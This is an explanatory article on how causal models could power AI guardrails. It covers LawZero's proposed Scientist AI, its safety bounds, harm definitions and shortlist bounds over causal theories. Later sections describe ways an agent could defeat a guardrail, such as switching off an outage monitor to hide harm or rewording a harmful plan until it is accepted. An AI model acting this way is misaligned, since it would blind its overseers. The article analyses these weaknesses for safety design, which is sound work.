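Dreamer-7B was trained on data that comes close to interventional. For about 3.1 million actions, a program clicked, typed or hovered at random on real web pages, and another model described the difference between the screenshots before and after. Choosing actions at random limits confounding, so Dreamer-7B's predictions for ordinary clicks should be roughly interventional. But Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions and potentially harmful data. Dreamer-7B may therefore tend to predict that clicks will work, much as video models trained on successful grasps tend to predict that the gripper will hold something. Its training data probably also included few of the irreversible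 actions that motivated the project.

The tests are less convincing. Completing a task shows that the agent chose well but does not show that its predictions were accurate. Gu and colleagues also compared correct actions with 279 plausible wrong ones, and the correct action scored at least as high as the wrong one in 87% of pairs for GPT-4o and 89% for Dreamer-7B. Ties counted as successes, so a simulator that predicted the same result for every action, and therefore scored them all equally, would have got 100%. Nobody compared the page the simulator described with the page that a wrong action actually produced. The scoring measures only progress on the task, so a purchase that starts a subscription without notice could get the top score.

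The evidence for the 2026 system CausalCompose has a similar gap, because *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* directly measures errors under intervention only in synthetic data. Gkountouras and colleagues compared their simulator's predictions with what happened after each action, but they did so in a virtual kitchen, which is far simpler than the web.

Researchers could test the simulator better on VisualWebArena, which runs on private copies of websites that they can reset. They could record the simulator's forecast, carry out the action whether or not it looks sensible, and compare the forecast with every change in the site's database, including changes that the page doesn't show.

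## How would Scientist AI learn and use a causal model of the world?

Scientist AI, a system planned by the nonprofit LawZero, would learn a causal model of the world from existing data, much of it text, and answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The system would first be used to check actions that other AI systems propose. LawZero wants it to have no goals of its own and to run no experiments, so the design depends on how much it can learn about causes from existing data alone.

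### The 2025 proposal

Bengio's team first set out the two-part design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them by their posterior probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories.

The team separates the world model from the inference machine because a short theory can have consequences that are very hard to work out. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, for example, but playing well takes a large neural network. The team therefore expects to need only enough real data to pick out the right theories. The world model could then generate as many practice questions as the inference machine needs, including questions about rare and dangerous situations.

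The system would learn wrong answers from practice questions based on a wrong theory, so the design keeps every plausible theory, not only the best one. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is certain to do harm, the system should report at least a 50% risk.

Existing methods for sampling theories in this way, such as DAG-GFlowNet, had handled only small problems. According to the proposal, nobody had yet shown how to scale them up.

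### Statements, causes and programs

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized the proposal mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Every variable in their design is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it can be included as part of a statement such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!". For the servers, the variables might include "the fault on server 12 at noon on Tuesday is severe" and "server 12 goes down by one o'clock".

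A causal model is a computer program, W. Given any statement v, the program returns its direct causes, some independent noise and a mechanism f_v, so that

v = f_v(direct causes of v, noise)

This is another form of structural causal model. Nobody could list an equation for every statement in English, but a program can apply one rule to every server at every hour. In practice, the programs must also ensure that no cause comes later than its effect.

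The system gives each program a prior probability that halves with every additional bit of length, then updates these probabilities on the dataset D. The ideal answer to a question about an action is again a posterior average, this time over programs. This average has too many terms to calculate, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the answers directly.

The preference for short programs can favour the wrong causal model. Of the two models that fit the server log when it omits severity, the one in which restarts help needs a hidden common cause. If this takes 10 more bits to describe, the prior favours the other model, in which restarts do harm, by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. A system trained only on this log would very confidently advise against restarts.

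Scientist AI would have much more data, including manuals, incident reports and the habits of engineers elsewhere. If explaining those data already requires a rule that people intervene mostly when things look bad, applying the rule to this company too takes few extra bits. Whether Scientist AI favors the right program therefore depends on how well the rest of the data establish such rules.

### One claim, from record to probability

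Suppose an engineer writes in an incident report that the fault on server 12 was severe. The system would handle the claim as follows:

1. Contextualization, a step that rewrites the training data, turns the sentence into "engineer A stated in Tuesday's incident report that the fault on server 12 was severe". This record is true even if the engineer was lying.
2. The claim itself, "the fault on server 12 was severe", becomes a hidden variable.
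3. The Explainer, a network that proposes hidden statements relevant to a question, must include this variable. It can add others, such as "the engineer had already restarted the server and needed a reason".
4. The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability. The system can average its answer over several sets of proposals.

Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proofs enter the data as plain facts.

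For example, suppose there are 1,000 such reports, 200 of them from engineers who need to justify a restart, and half the faults in each group are severe. The engineers with this motive always call the fault severe, while the others do so for 80% of severe faults and 10% of mild ones. Of the 560 reports of a severe fault (200 + 320 + 40), 420 are correct (100 + 320), or 75%. If the Explainer proposes the engineer's motive as a hidden statement, the Predictor can refine this answer to 50% for engineers with the motive and 89% for the rest.

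A language model trained to imitate the reports would learn to write "severe" 56% of the time, whereas the Predictor should learn that 50% of the faults are severe and that some engineers exaggerate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give a broader example in *The Scientist AI*. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn about those people from contextualized data without necessarily accepting their claims.

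But the system can't tell from the reports alone who exaggerates, because they would fit equally well if every engineer were accurate and 56% of the faults were severe. It needs other evidence about the same faults, such as sensor readings. Bengio and colleagues expect that a single fact will usually explain many records from different sources, and that this will tie each hidden variable to its intended meaning, but they present this as an assumption to test. The whole design depends on contextualization, yet they list what this step must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it.

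The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the generator, compare it to someone who offers a proof and the Predictor to someone who checks it. A misleading explanation does little harm if the Predictor correctly gives it a low probability. A missing explanation is more worrying, because the system may then overlook a cause.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

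A prediction can affect the outcome once people read it, a problem known as performative prediction. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this week if the published probability of failure is below 30%, which depositors ignore, but a 90% chance if it is 30% or higher, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money.

Bengio and colleagues treat a released prediction as an intervention. Write Q for the Predictor's estimate and R for the number the system releases. For a question about y in context x, a self-consistent release q satisfies

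q = Q(y given x, do(R = q))

For the bank, both 5% and 90% satisfy this equation. Either forecast would be well calibrated once published, so a forecaster judged only by accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would affect whether a bank run is likely. In the LawZero design, separate code called the scaffold chooses between such forecasts using criteria that people have written and audited, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

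Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. If drivers stay home whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 20% after such a forecast and 80% after any other. The scaffold can then publish the forecast closest to the real chance that results from it. Here that forecast is 50%, which is still 30 percentage points too low.

The do-operator also keeps the Predictor from treating its own forecast as evidence about the past. An intervention on the released number may change the Predictor's estimates of the future, but not of the past. A forecaster who publishes 90% has usually seen bad accounts, so an outsider could reasonably take the forecast as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If the Predictor drew the same inference from its own output, it would repeat the error of the model that opened a box at random and concluded that the prize must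 be inside.

Developers could teach this by including in the training data questions with an explicit do and small artificial cases where a forecast changes the outcome. The formal requirement covers only the system's own releases. To judge another agent's restart, the Predictor must also answer questions about do(restart), which requires learning the right mechanisms from data about the world. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately answering questions of the form "what if you were to output q" remains an open problem.

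### Training without a stake in the outcome

An AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts over the long run would have a reason to make the world more predictable. LawZero tries to remove such incentives through consequence invariance. Informally, this means training never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions based on how well those versions did after release.

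Training uses a fixed dataset and pushes the Predictor towards the posterior for that dataset. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to keep these forecasts from influencing what it believes about the past:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; Q_past held fixed)

J is the training loss. The first term fits explanations to the data, and the second extends those explanations to the future but cannot change them. Later observations can be added to the dataset for the next training run.

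The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be any relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that somebody will toss tomorrow. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y given x) = Q(σy given σx)

A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has this symmetry too.

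In their example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right in each round. If the Predictor releases a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the number while always making correct forecasts. But swapping left and right leaves the past and the prior unchanged, so an invariant Predictor must treat +5 and −5 alike and can't pull the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards zero, because the swap doesn't move zero.

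Protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. Most outcomes that people care about, such as whether a company keeps its AI system running, have no obvious mirror image with the same prior probability. For these outcomes, the informal rule about training signals probably provides more of the protection than the formal symmetry does.

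### The safety bound

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. All possible Predictors are sorted into bands by their training loss, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

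The proof is a few lines of algebra. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, because nobody can calculate either in practice. The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, severely harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might require the guardrail to miss 100 warning signs for each user. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only a share of 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, would make all 10,000 errors.

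Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Independent errors would be surprising in a neural network, because one wrong rule, such as that gradual persuasion is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The share would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with common patterns of error. Intuition about random networks is also a poor guide, because nearly all of them predict badly, and the bound holds only if dangerous Predictors are rare even among the tiny minority that predict well.

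They propose testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior itself, which is its most important limit for a guardrail that judges causes. If the data lead the posterior to assign a low probability of harm to a dangerous action, a Predictor that matches the posterior doesn't count as dangerous, and the bound can hold while the guardrail approves the action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the covered risk as the Predictor developing hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agents built on top of the Predictor. A hidden confounder would cause an honest mistake, but that mistake could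 recur.

### Three assumptions about causes

Whether the posterior is right about an action depends mainly on three assumptions in the paper by Bengio and colleagues.

At least one program in the class must reproduce the true probabilities. This assumption is easier to accept than it is for methods that allow no hidden causes, because the programs can be of any length and can express any known scientific theory. Finding the correct program is harder. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A network may give no weight to a good theory that the search misses. The proposed remedy is to supply every theory that human scientists have published, so that the system at least doesn't overlook those.

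**The data are informative.** Let O be all the variables that somebody could observe, along with whatever follows from them. As the number of records n grows, the information that the dataset contains about the causal model must approach the information in O:

I(D; W) → I(O; W)

The condition can hold even if the data never identify the correct model. For example, an endless server log that omits severity can fit two models, leaving the posterior divided between them. For the system to learn the effect of a restart, O has to include something that distinguishes the models, such as severity readings or the results of an experiment.

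Scientist AI's causal model relies on the assumption that every future variable shares its mechanism with some past variable. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of physical laws. But a system with limited computing power can't predict outages from particle physics, so it has to use approximate rules about servers and engineers. The 2025 proposal notes that such approximate theories may be valid only within certain domains. The assumption is therefore most secure at the level of fundamental physics, where the system can't compute useful predictions.

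The assumption also doesn't help with a mechanism that never showed up in the data, as in the double restart. The preference for short programs makes things worse there by favoring a wrong program. "Restarts never interrupt the service" fits all 300 recorded restarts and is shorter than the correct program, in which the service needs at least one machine.

### Learning causes without acting

Critics object that a system that never acts can't learn causes, which is true if it has only observations and makes no causal assumptions. Text written by people helps a little because its claims about everyday causes are usually right, but it can't reveal a confounder that nobody noticed.

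The objection is much weaker for a system that can read about experiments. Suppose the company makes 200 restart decisions by coin toss and publishes the results. In the causal program, the coin is then the only cause of each restart, so

P(outage given restart, in the trial) = P(outage given do(restart))

The results of an experiment provide the same information whether or not the reader carried out the experiment. Medical trials, laboratory measurements and the results of running programs would all give Scientist AI such evidence. It would still have to judge whether an experiment took place as reported, and allow for researchers' tendency to publish striking results.

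However, a reader can't choose which experiments people have run. If the two explanations of the server log are equally probable, another 1,000 rows give no information about which is right, but a large enough trial gives almost one bit, enough to settle the question. An agent could run that trial at once, whereas the system in the 2025 proposal suggests experiments for humans to carry out, favouring those it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. A guardrail would screen the suggestions for danger. Audited code outside the Predictor may also search databases or run simulations.

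This seems a good answer to the claim that Scientist AI could not learn any causes at all. It is less convincing on speed, because a laboratory whose AI systems run their own experiments may learn faster. It also does not cover actions that nobody has tried, although an agent would have the same problem when trying an action could be catastrophic.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

A network may use information that it never expresses in its answers. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a Predictor could represent internally that an agent's plan will fail but still report a low risk.

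Bengio and colleagues reply that the system has to express its explanations as statements whose probabilities affect the final answer. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the inconsistency should raise the training loss. People can also ask directly whether a hidden statement is true, instead of asking what an expert would say.

They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because some internal knowledge may have no verbal form. Their definition of an accurate Predictor permits such knowledge, since it limits unwarranted confidence in the answers but doesn't constrain what the network represents internally. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to cause coordinated errors, which the safety bound is meant to make unlikely. The earlier doubts about whether such errors are rare apply to this argument too.

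Without any hidden goal, the Predictor's quick answer could still rely on the raw association between restarts and outages, even if the Explainer correctly states that severe faults lead to both. Developers could test for this by changing how often engineers in simulated data respond to severe faults by restarting. If the system uses the stated mechanism, its answer for do(restart) should stay the same.

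### What exists so far

Scientist AI could also be developed too late to be useful. The 2025 proposal says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and the strongest AI systems keep improving. The proposal therefore has two stages. The short-term stage is to adapt an existing language model to suggest what might go wrong with a request and estimate the risk. The longer-term stage is to train a full system from scratch.

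The theoretical argument for safety applies mainly to the full system. Bengio and colleagues specify a Predictor that does not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model may already imitate human goals. They say experiments with pretrained models could provide evidence for the approach. A guardrail built from a pretrained model would be available sooner, but it would not have the same argument for its safety.

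The July 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and proposed experiments, but no test results. One proposed experiment would check whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where its training data contain almost only claims. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scale, but they report no results. LawZero says it is also researching agents based on the Predictor, which the current safety argument doesn't cover.

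Canada and Germany have jointly promised LawZero up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

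## How is a predicted effect turned into a decision to allow or block an action?

A guardrail uses a predicted probability of harm to decide whether to allow or block an action. People first have to define what counts as harm, because whether a forecast is acceptable can depend on the definition.

### Bad outcomes and worse outcomes

The simplest definition of harm counts every bad outcome, so an outage after a restart is a harm whether the restart caused it or failed to prevent it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows what this definition leaves out by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

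| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues therefore count only the amount by which an action leaves someone worse off than a baseline action would have. If action a led to outcome y, then

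harm = Σ_y′ P(y′ under the baseline action, given a and y) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and y′ ranges over the outcomes that the baseline action might have produced. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the baseline is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

Benefit has the same formula as harm, with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average effect of the action. This is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so an agent that maximises the average outcome has no preference between them. A harm-averse agent maximises U − λ × harm, where a larger λ means more aversion to harm.

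Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20. An assistant that penalises variance rescales or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the penalty includes the market's ordinary fluctuations. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade once its harm aversion, λ, is above about 12.

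The team also applied the definition to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to trial data. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and symptom improvement by only 2%. These results depend on how the model links one patient's responses to different doses, which can't be tested in a trial that gives each patient one dose.

A trial could not determine the expected harm of either treatment. It would find 80% survival with either one and 50% without, which is consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Similarly, restarts could prevent a net 15 outages per hundred faults whether or not they cause any. A guardrail based on counterfactual harm would therefore need a structural causal model that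 no experiment can fully confirm, or would have to use an upper bound on the harm.

Richens and colleagues nonetheless prove that an objective can favour needlessly harmful actions if it ignores counterfactuals and scores only the situation, the action and the outcome. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. If outcomes matter enough to the user, then for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make it favour a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining in the changed environment. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is.

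### The heart attack and the drowning soldier

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise can also miss a harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

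Beckers and colleagues define harm by two conditions. The person must end up below a default level of wellbeing, and the event, rather than some alternative, must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. When they test for causation, they can hold other facts at their actual values. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, but a cannonball would otherwise have killed him. If they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring effects that run through the cannonball. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore gives the modeller too much freedom.

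The two definitions give different answers in a case that Richens and colleagues raise against their rivals. An officer on the bank could try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, staying did no harm compared with attempting a rescue, because the soldier would have died either way. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, staying did harm him, because the first sharpshooter never fired, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded.

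For a guardrail, the first verdict seems more useful, since forcing the officer into the water would have saved nobody. Beckers and colleagues, however, want a definition that courts and regulators can apply after an accident to determine who did what to whom.

### Worse than what?

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether an action counts as harmful. Suppose a patient with the disease dies untreated. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1, that treatment is the natural baseline. It would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm of not treating is 0.6. If a passer-by had no duty of care, the baseline is not treating, so the same inaction causes zero harm.

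Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is whatever the guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare fatal allergy counts as having harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is only a point of comparison, not a judgement about what was right, so one can pick "no treatment" as the baseline and find the harm. The reply works, but it means that the formula doesn't determine the baseline. The other definition requires a similar choice of the default level of wellbeing. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States but not in much of Europe.

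The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. It would crash in 8 seconds, and its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and a worse crash, and concludes that the car protected Bob. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have swerved to safety. If the model includes that third option, the fence was worse for him than an available alternative. The definition shows that they disagree about which options to include, but it doesn't settle who is right.

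### Scientist AI's excess-harm rule

Scientist AI has a fixed baseline, which is to say nothing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues let people name a harmful event H. The system then compares the probability of H if it releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, in the current context c:

excess = logit P(H given c, do(release)) − logit P(H given c, do(withhold))

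The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A negative excess counts as zero. If the excess reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

Log-odds make the rule stricter about rare harms than about common ones. If the limit is 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the system withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the excess is 1.10. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 40% to 50%, an excess of 0.41, although that answer adds 50 times as much risk in absolute terms. Designers who worry about common harms would need an absolute limit as well. The formulas also treat any probability below a small floor as equal to the floor, which stops negligible risks from triggering the rule.

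Both terms are do-probabilities, so experiments can in principle estimate them, which isn't true of counterfactual harm. But the rule can't distinguish the two treatments, because each lowers the probability of death from 50% to 20% and so has an excess of zero.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the rule assumes withholding is the safe choice. This is usually true for a system that answers questions, but not for an agent that looks after faulty servers, where refusing to act raises the outage rate. They say such cases need separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action.

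Small permitted risks can also accumulate. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, and the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 148. A harm's probability would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%, even though every answer passed the check. The proposed remedy is a risk budget for the whole deployment, which the system would divide among its answers. How to divide it safely is still an open question.

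### Two bounds for an unknown theory

These rules treat the probability of harm as a single number, but several causal theories may fit the data and give different numbers. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio and colleagues, addresses this problem for harm defined as any yes-or-no event. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but we don't know which. If the theories' estimates are averaged, a majority of wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate is always safe if the correct theory is among the candidates, but it lets any single theory block an action, however implausible that theory is. The paper's two main bounds are meant to fall between these two approaches.

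One bound relies on a single cautious theory. Write τ for a theory, D for the data and x for the proposed action and its context. Choose the theory that maximises

P(τ given D) × P(harm given x, τ, D)

After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the chosen theory's estimate. This is because the true theory then has the highest posterior, so any theory with a higher product of posterior and estimated harm must have a higher estimate of harm.

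This bound requires that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that no two theories predict the same distribution of data, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent that learns as it acts breaks the last condition, because what it has learned changes what it does next. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The other bound uses a shortlist. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep the nth theory if

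P(τ_n given D) ≥ α × [P(τ_1 given D) + … + P(τ_n given D)]

A small α gives a long list. The bound is the highest estimate of harm on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds it, at any time or for any action, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The observations don't have to be independent, and different theories may make identical predictions, but the true theory must have a prior above zero. The argument is that data seldom lower the true theory's probability by a large factor. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

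### Three theories about one restart

Suppose an agent proposes to restart one machine of a pair on a busy afternoon, and three theories disagree about whether the other machine can carry the load:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| The other machine copes easily | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| It copes, with little to spare | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| It almost always fails | 0.1 | 0.9 |

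The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.111. The shortlist is built by dividing each posterior by the running total, which gives 1 for the top theory, 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33 for the next and 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1 for the last. An α of 0.2 drops the last theory, and an α of 0.05 keeps all three. The single-theory bound uses the last theory, because 0.1 × 0.9 is the largest product.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision if the limit is 0.2 |
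|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.111 | Allow |
| Shortlist, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | Allow |
| Shortlist, α = 0.05 | 0.9 | Block |
| Single cautious theory | 0.9 | Block |

Every row uses the same data, theories and limit, so the choice of α determines whether the restart goes ahead. With α at 0.2, the bound that is meant to be cautious is lower than the plain average, because dropping the pessimistic theory removes most of the estimated risk.

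The theorem restricts the choice of α. If each theory started with a prior of 1/3, an α of 0.2 would guarantee only that the bound holds with a probability of just under 40%. An α of 0.05 raises this to almost 85%, and 99% requires an α below 0.0033. With millions of theories, the true one might start with a prior of one in a million, and α would have to be even smaller than that. The shortlist would then include almost every theory the data haven't firmly ruled out.

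### Theories that no log can separate

More data usually lowers the probability of wrong theories, but it can't distinguish between two causal theories that predict the same observations and disagree about an action's effect. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that every theory has such an alternative. For example, the server log that omits severity can't show whether restarts prevent outages or cause them. If the theory that restarts cause outages has a prior of 0.9, its posterior stays at 0.9.

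This violates a condition of the single-theory bound, which requires theories to predict different data. The shortlist bound still applies, but what it recommends depends on which theories make the list. Suppose the guardrail blocks anything with an outage risk above 0.3:

| Theories on the shortlist | Highest risk, restart | Highest risk, leave running | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "restarts cause outages" | 0.34 | 0.28 | Leaving it running |
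| Only "restarts prevent outages" | 0.25 | 0.40 | Restarting |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.40 | Neither |

If the harmful theory has a posterior of 0.9 and the other theory has 0.1, an α of 0.2 keeps only the harmful theory, and an α of 0.05 keeps both. So the prior and the degree of caution determine the decision, and the log does not affect it.

In the last row, the server has to be either restarted or left alone, and extra caution doesn't protect the company because either option might be the dangerous one. A guardrail that falls back on inaction leaves the server running, which has the same effect as the manager's ban on restarts if restarts really do prevent outages. An experiment would offer better protection. If coin tosses decided 200 restarts, the results would typically multiply the odds in favour of the true theory by nearly 200, enough to turn odds of 9 to 1 against it into about 20 to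 1 in its favour.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with several arms. This one has 10 arms and explodes if it pays out too much. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average payout is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each actual payout varies around that average. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by treating the theories as equally probable and updates their probabilities after every pull.

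The machine explodes when a payout exceeds a limit, set at roughly the average payout of the best arm in a typical game. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This conflict is meant to resemble that of a company whose profits are at odds with safety. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

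Over 10,000 games, the results showed a plain trade-off between deaths and reward:

- A guardrail that cheated by using the true theory had almost no deaths when it allowed only very small risks. When it allowed a 10% risk per pull, deaths were common. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.
- Averaging over theories gave no deaths at strict limits. At looser limits the agent died often and generally earned less than it did with the cheating guardrail.
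- The shortlist with α close to 1 rejected few arms, so the agent died often. It earned more for the risk, up to the point where it died too early to collect.
- The shortlist with α close to 0 rejected nearly every arm, which kept both deaths and reward low. The single-theory bound was similarly conservative, although its conditions didn't hold here.

Intermediate values of α did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse, so the more elaborate rule brought no consistent benefit.

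A further test let the agent pull arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and compared the shortlist bound with the true risk. The bound was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But with a large α, it was usually too low for arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%. It did well overall because of the less dangerous arms, where an error matters least. Because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001.

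Some conditions of the experiment also favored the guardrails. The true theory was always among the candidates, there were few enough theories to compute the posteriors exactly, and each pull showed the agent directly what that arm does. The experiment tests caution under ordinary uncertainty, with no hidden confounder.

### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records, such as an outage monitor's log, and an agent may be able to interfere with them. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable stands for real outages or for outages that the monitor reports. While the monitor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds don't change.

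Now suppose an agent switches off the monitor and then causes an outage, so the record shows no outage. If this error has a probability of 1% under the first theory and 100% under the second, it shifts the odds by 100 to 1 towards the second theory, under which only reported outages count. If the two theories were equally probable before, the first theory, which is correct, now has a posterior of about 0.01 and drops off a shortlist with an α of 0.05. The guardrail would then allow actions that cause unrecorded outages.

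The proposed remedy is to act before the first failure. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist for as long as the monitor works. If tampering with the monitor also counts as harm under the theory about real outages, the guardrail can block the attempt. This requires somebody to have included tampering in the definition of harm, and the guardrail to recognise it in advance. An accidental fault in the monitor would mislead the guardrail just as badly.

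### Overcaution and loopholes

If the shortlist is long, it will contain some absurd theories. The theory that the next restart will erase every disk fits any number of safe past restarts. Data can't refute it until the next restart happens, and then the same prediction can be made about the one after. To limit how much such theories hamper the agent, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. Each safe restart by the mentor is evidence against theories that predicted disaster. It would be weaker evidence against a theory in which restarts are dangerous only when the AI agent performs them, and a mentor can't demonstrate an action that everyone considers too dangerous to take.

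Both bounds also assume exact posteriors, which no real system will have. A neural network would have to approximate them, and approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Complete theories of the world would be too large to search while an agent waits for permission to act. One suggestion is to use partial theories, much as people do when they cautiously imagine what could go wrong.

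The usual way to handle approximation errors is a safety margin. If a network's estimates are within 0.03 of the correct posterior on 99% of ordinary questions, a guardrail with a limit of 0.2 can block any action with an estimate above 0.17. This margin may be too small for the remaining 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy guarantee for Scientist AI covers questions as they usually arise, and that a Predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones. An agent that rewords a harmful plan until the guardrail accepts it is searching for those rare questions, so the 99% figure no longer applies. Bengio and colleagues also propose a separate estimate of the Predictor's error, which would tighten the limit where the Predictor is least reliable, but an agent could look for mistakes in that estimate too.

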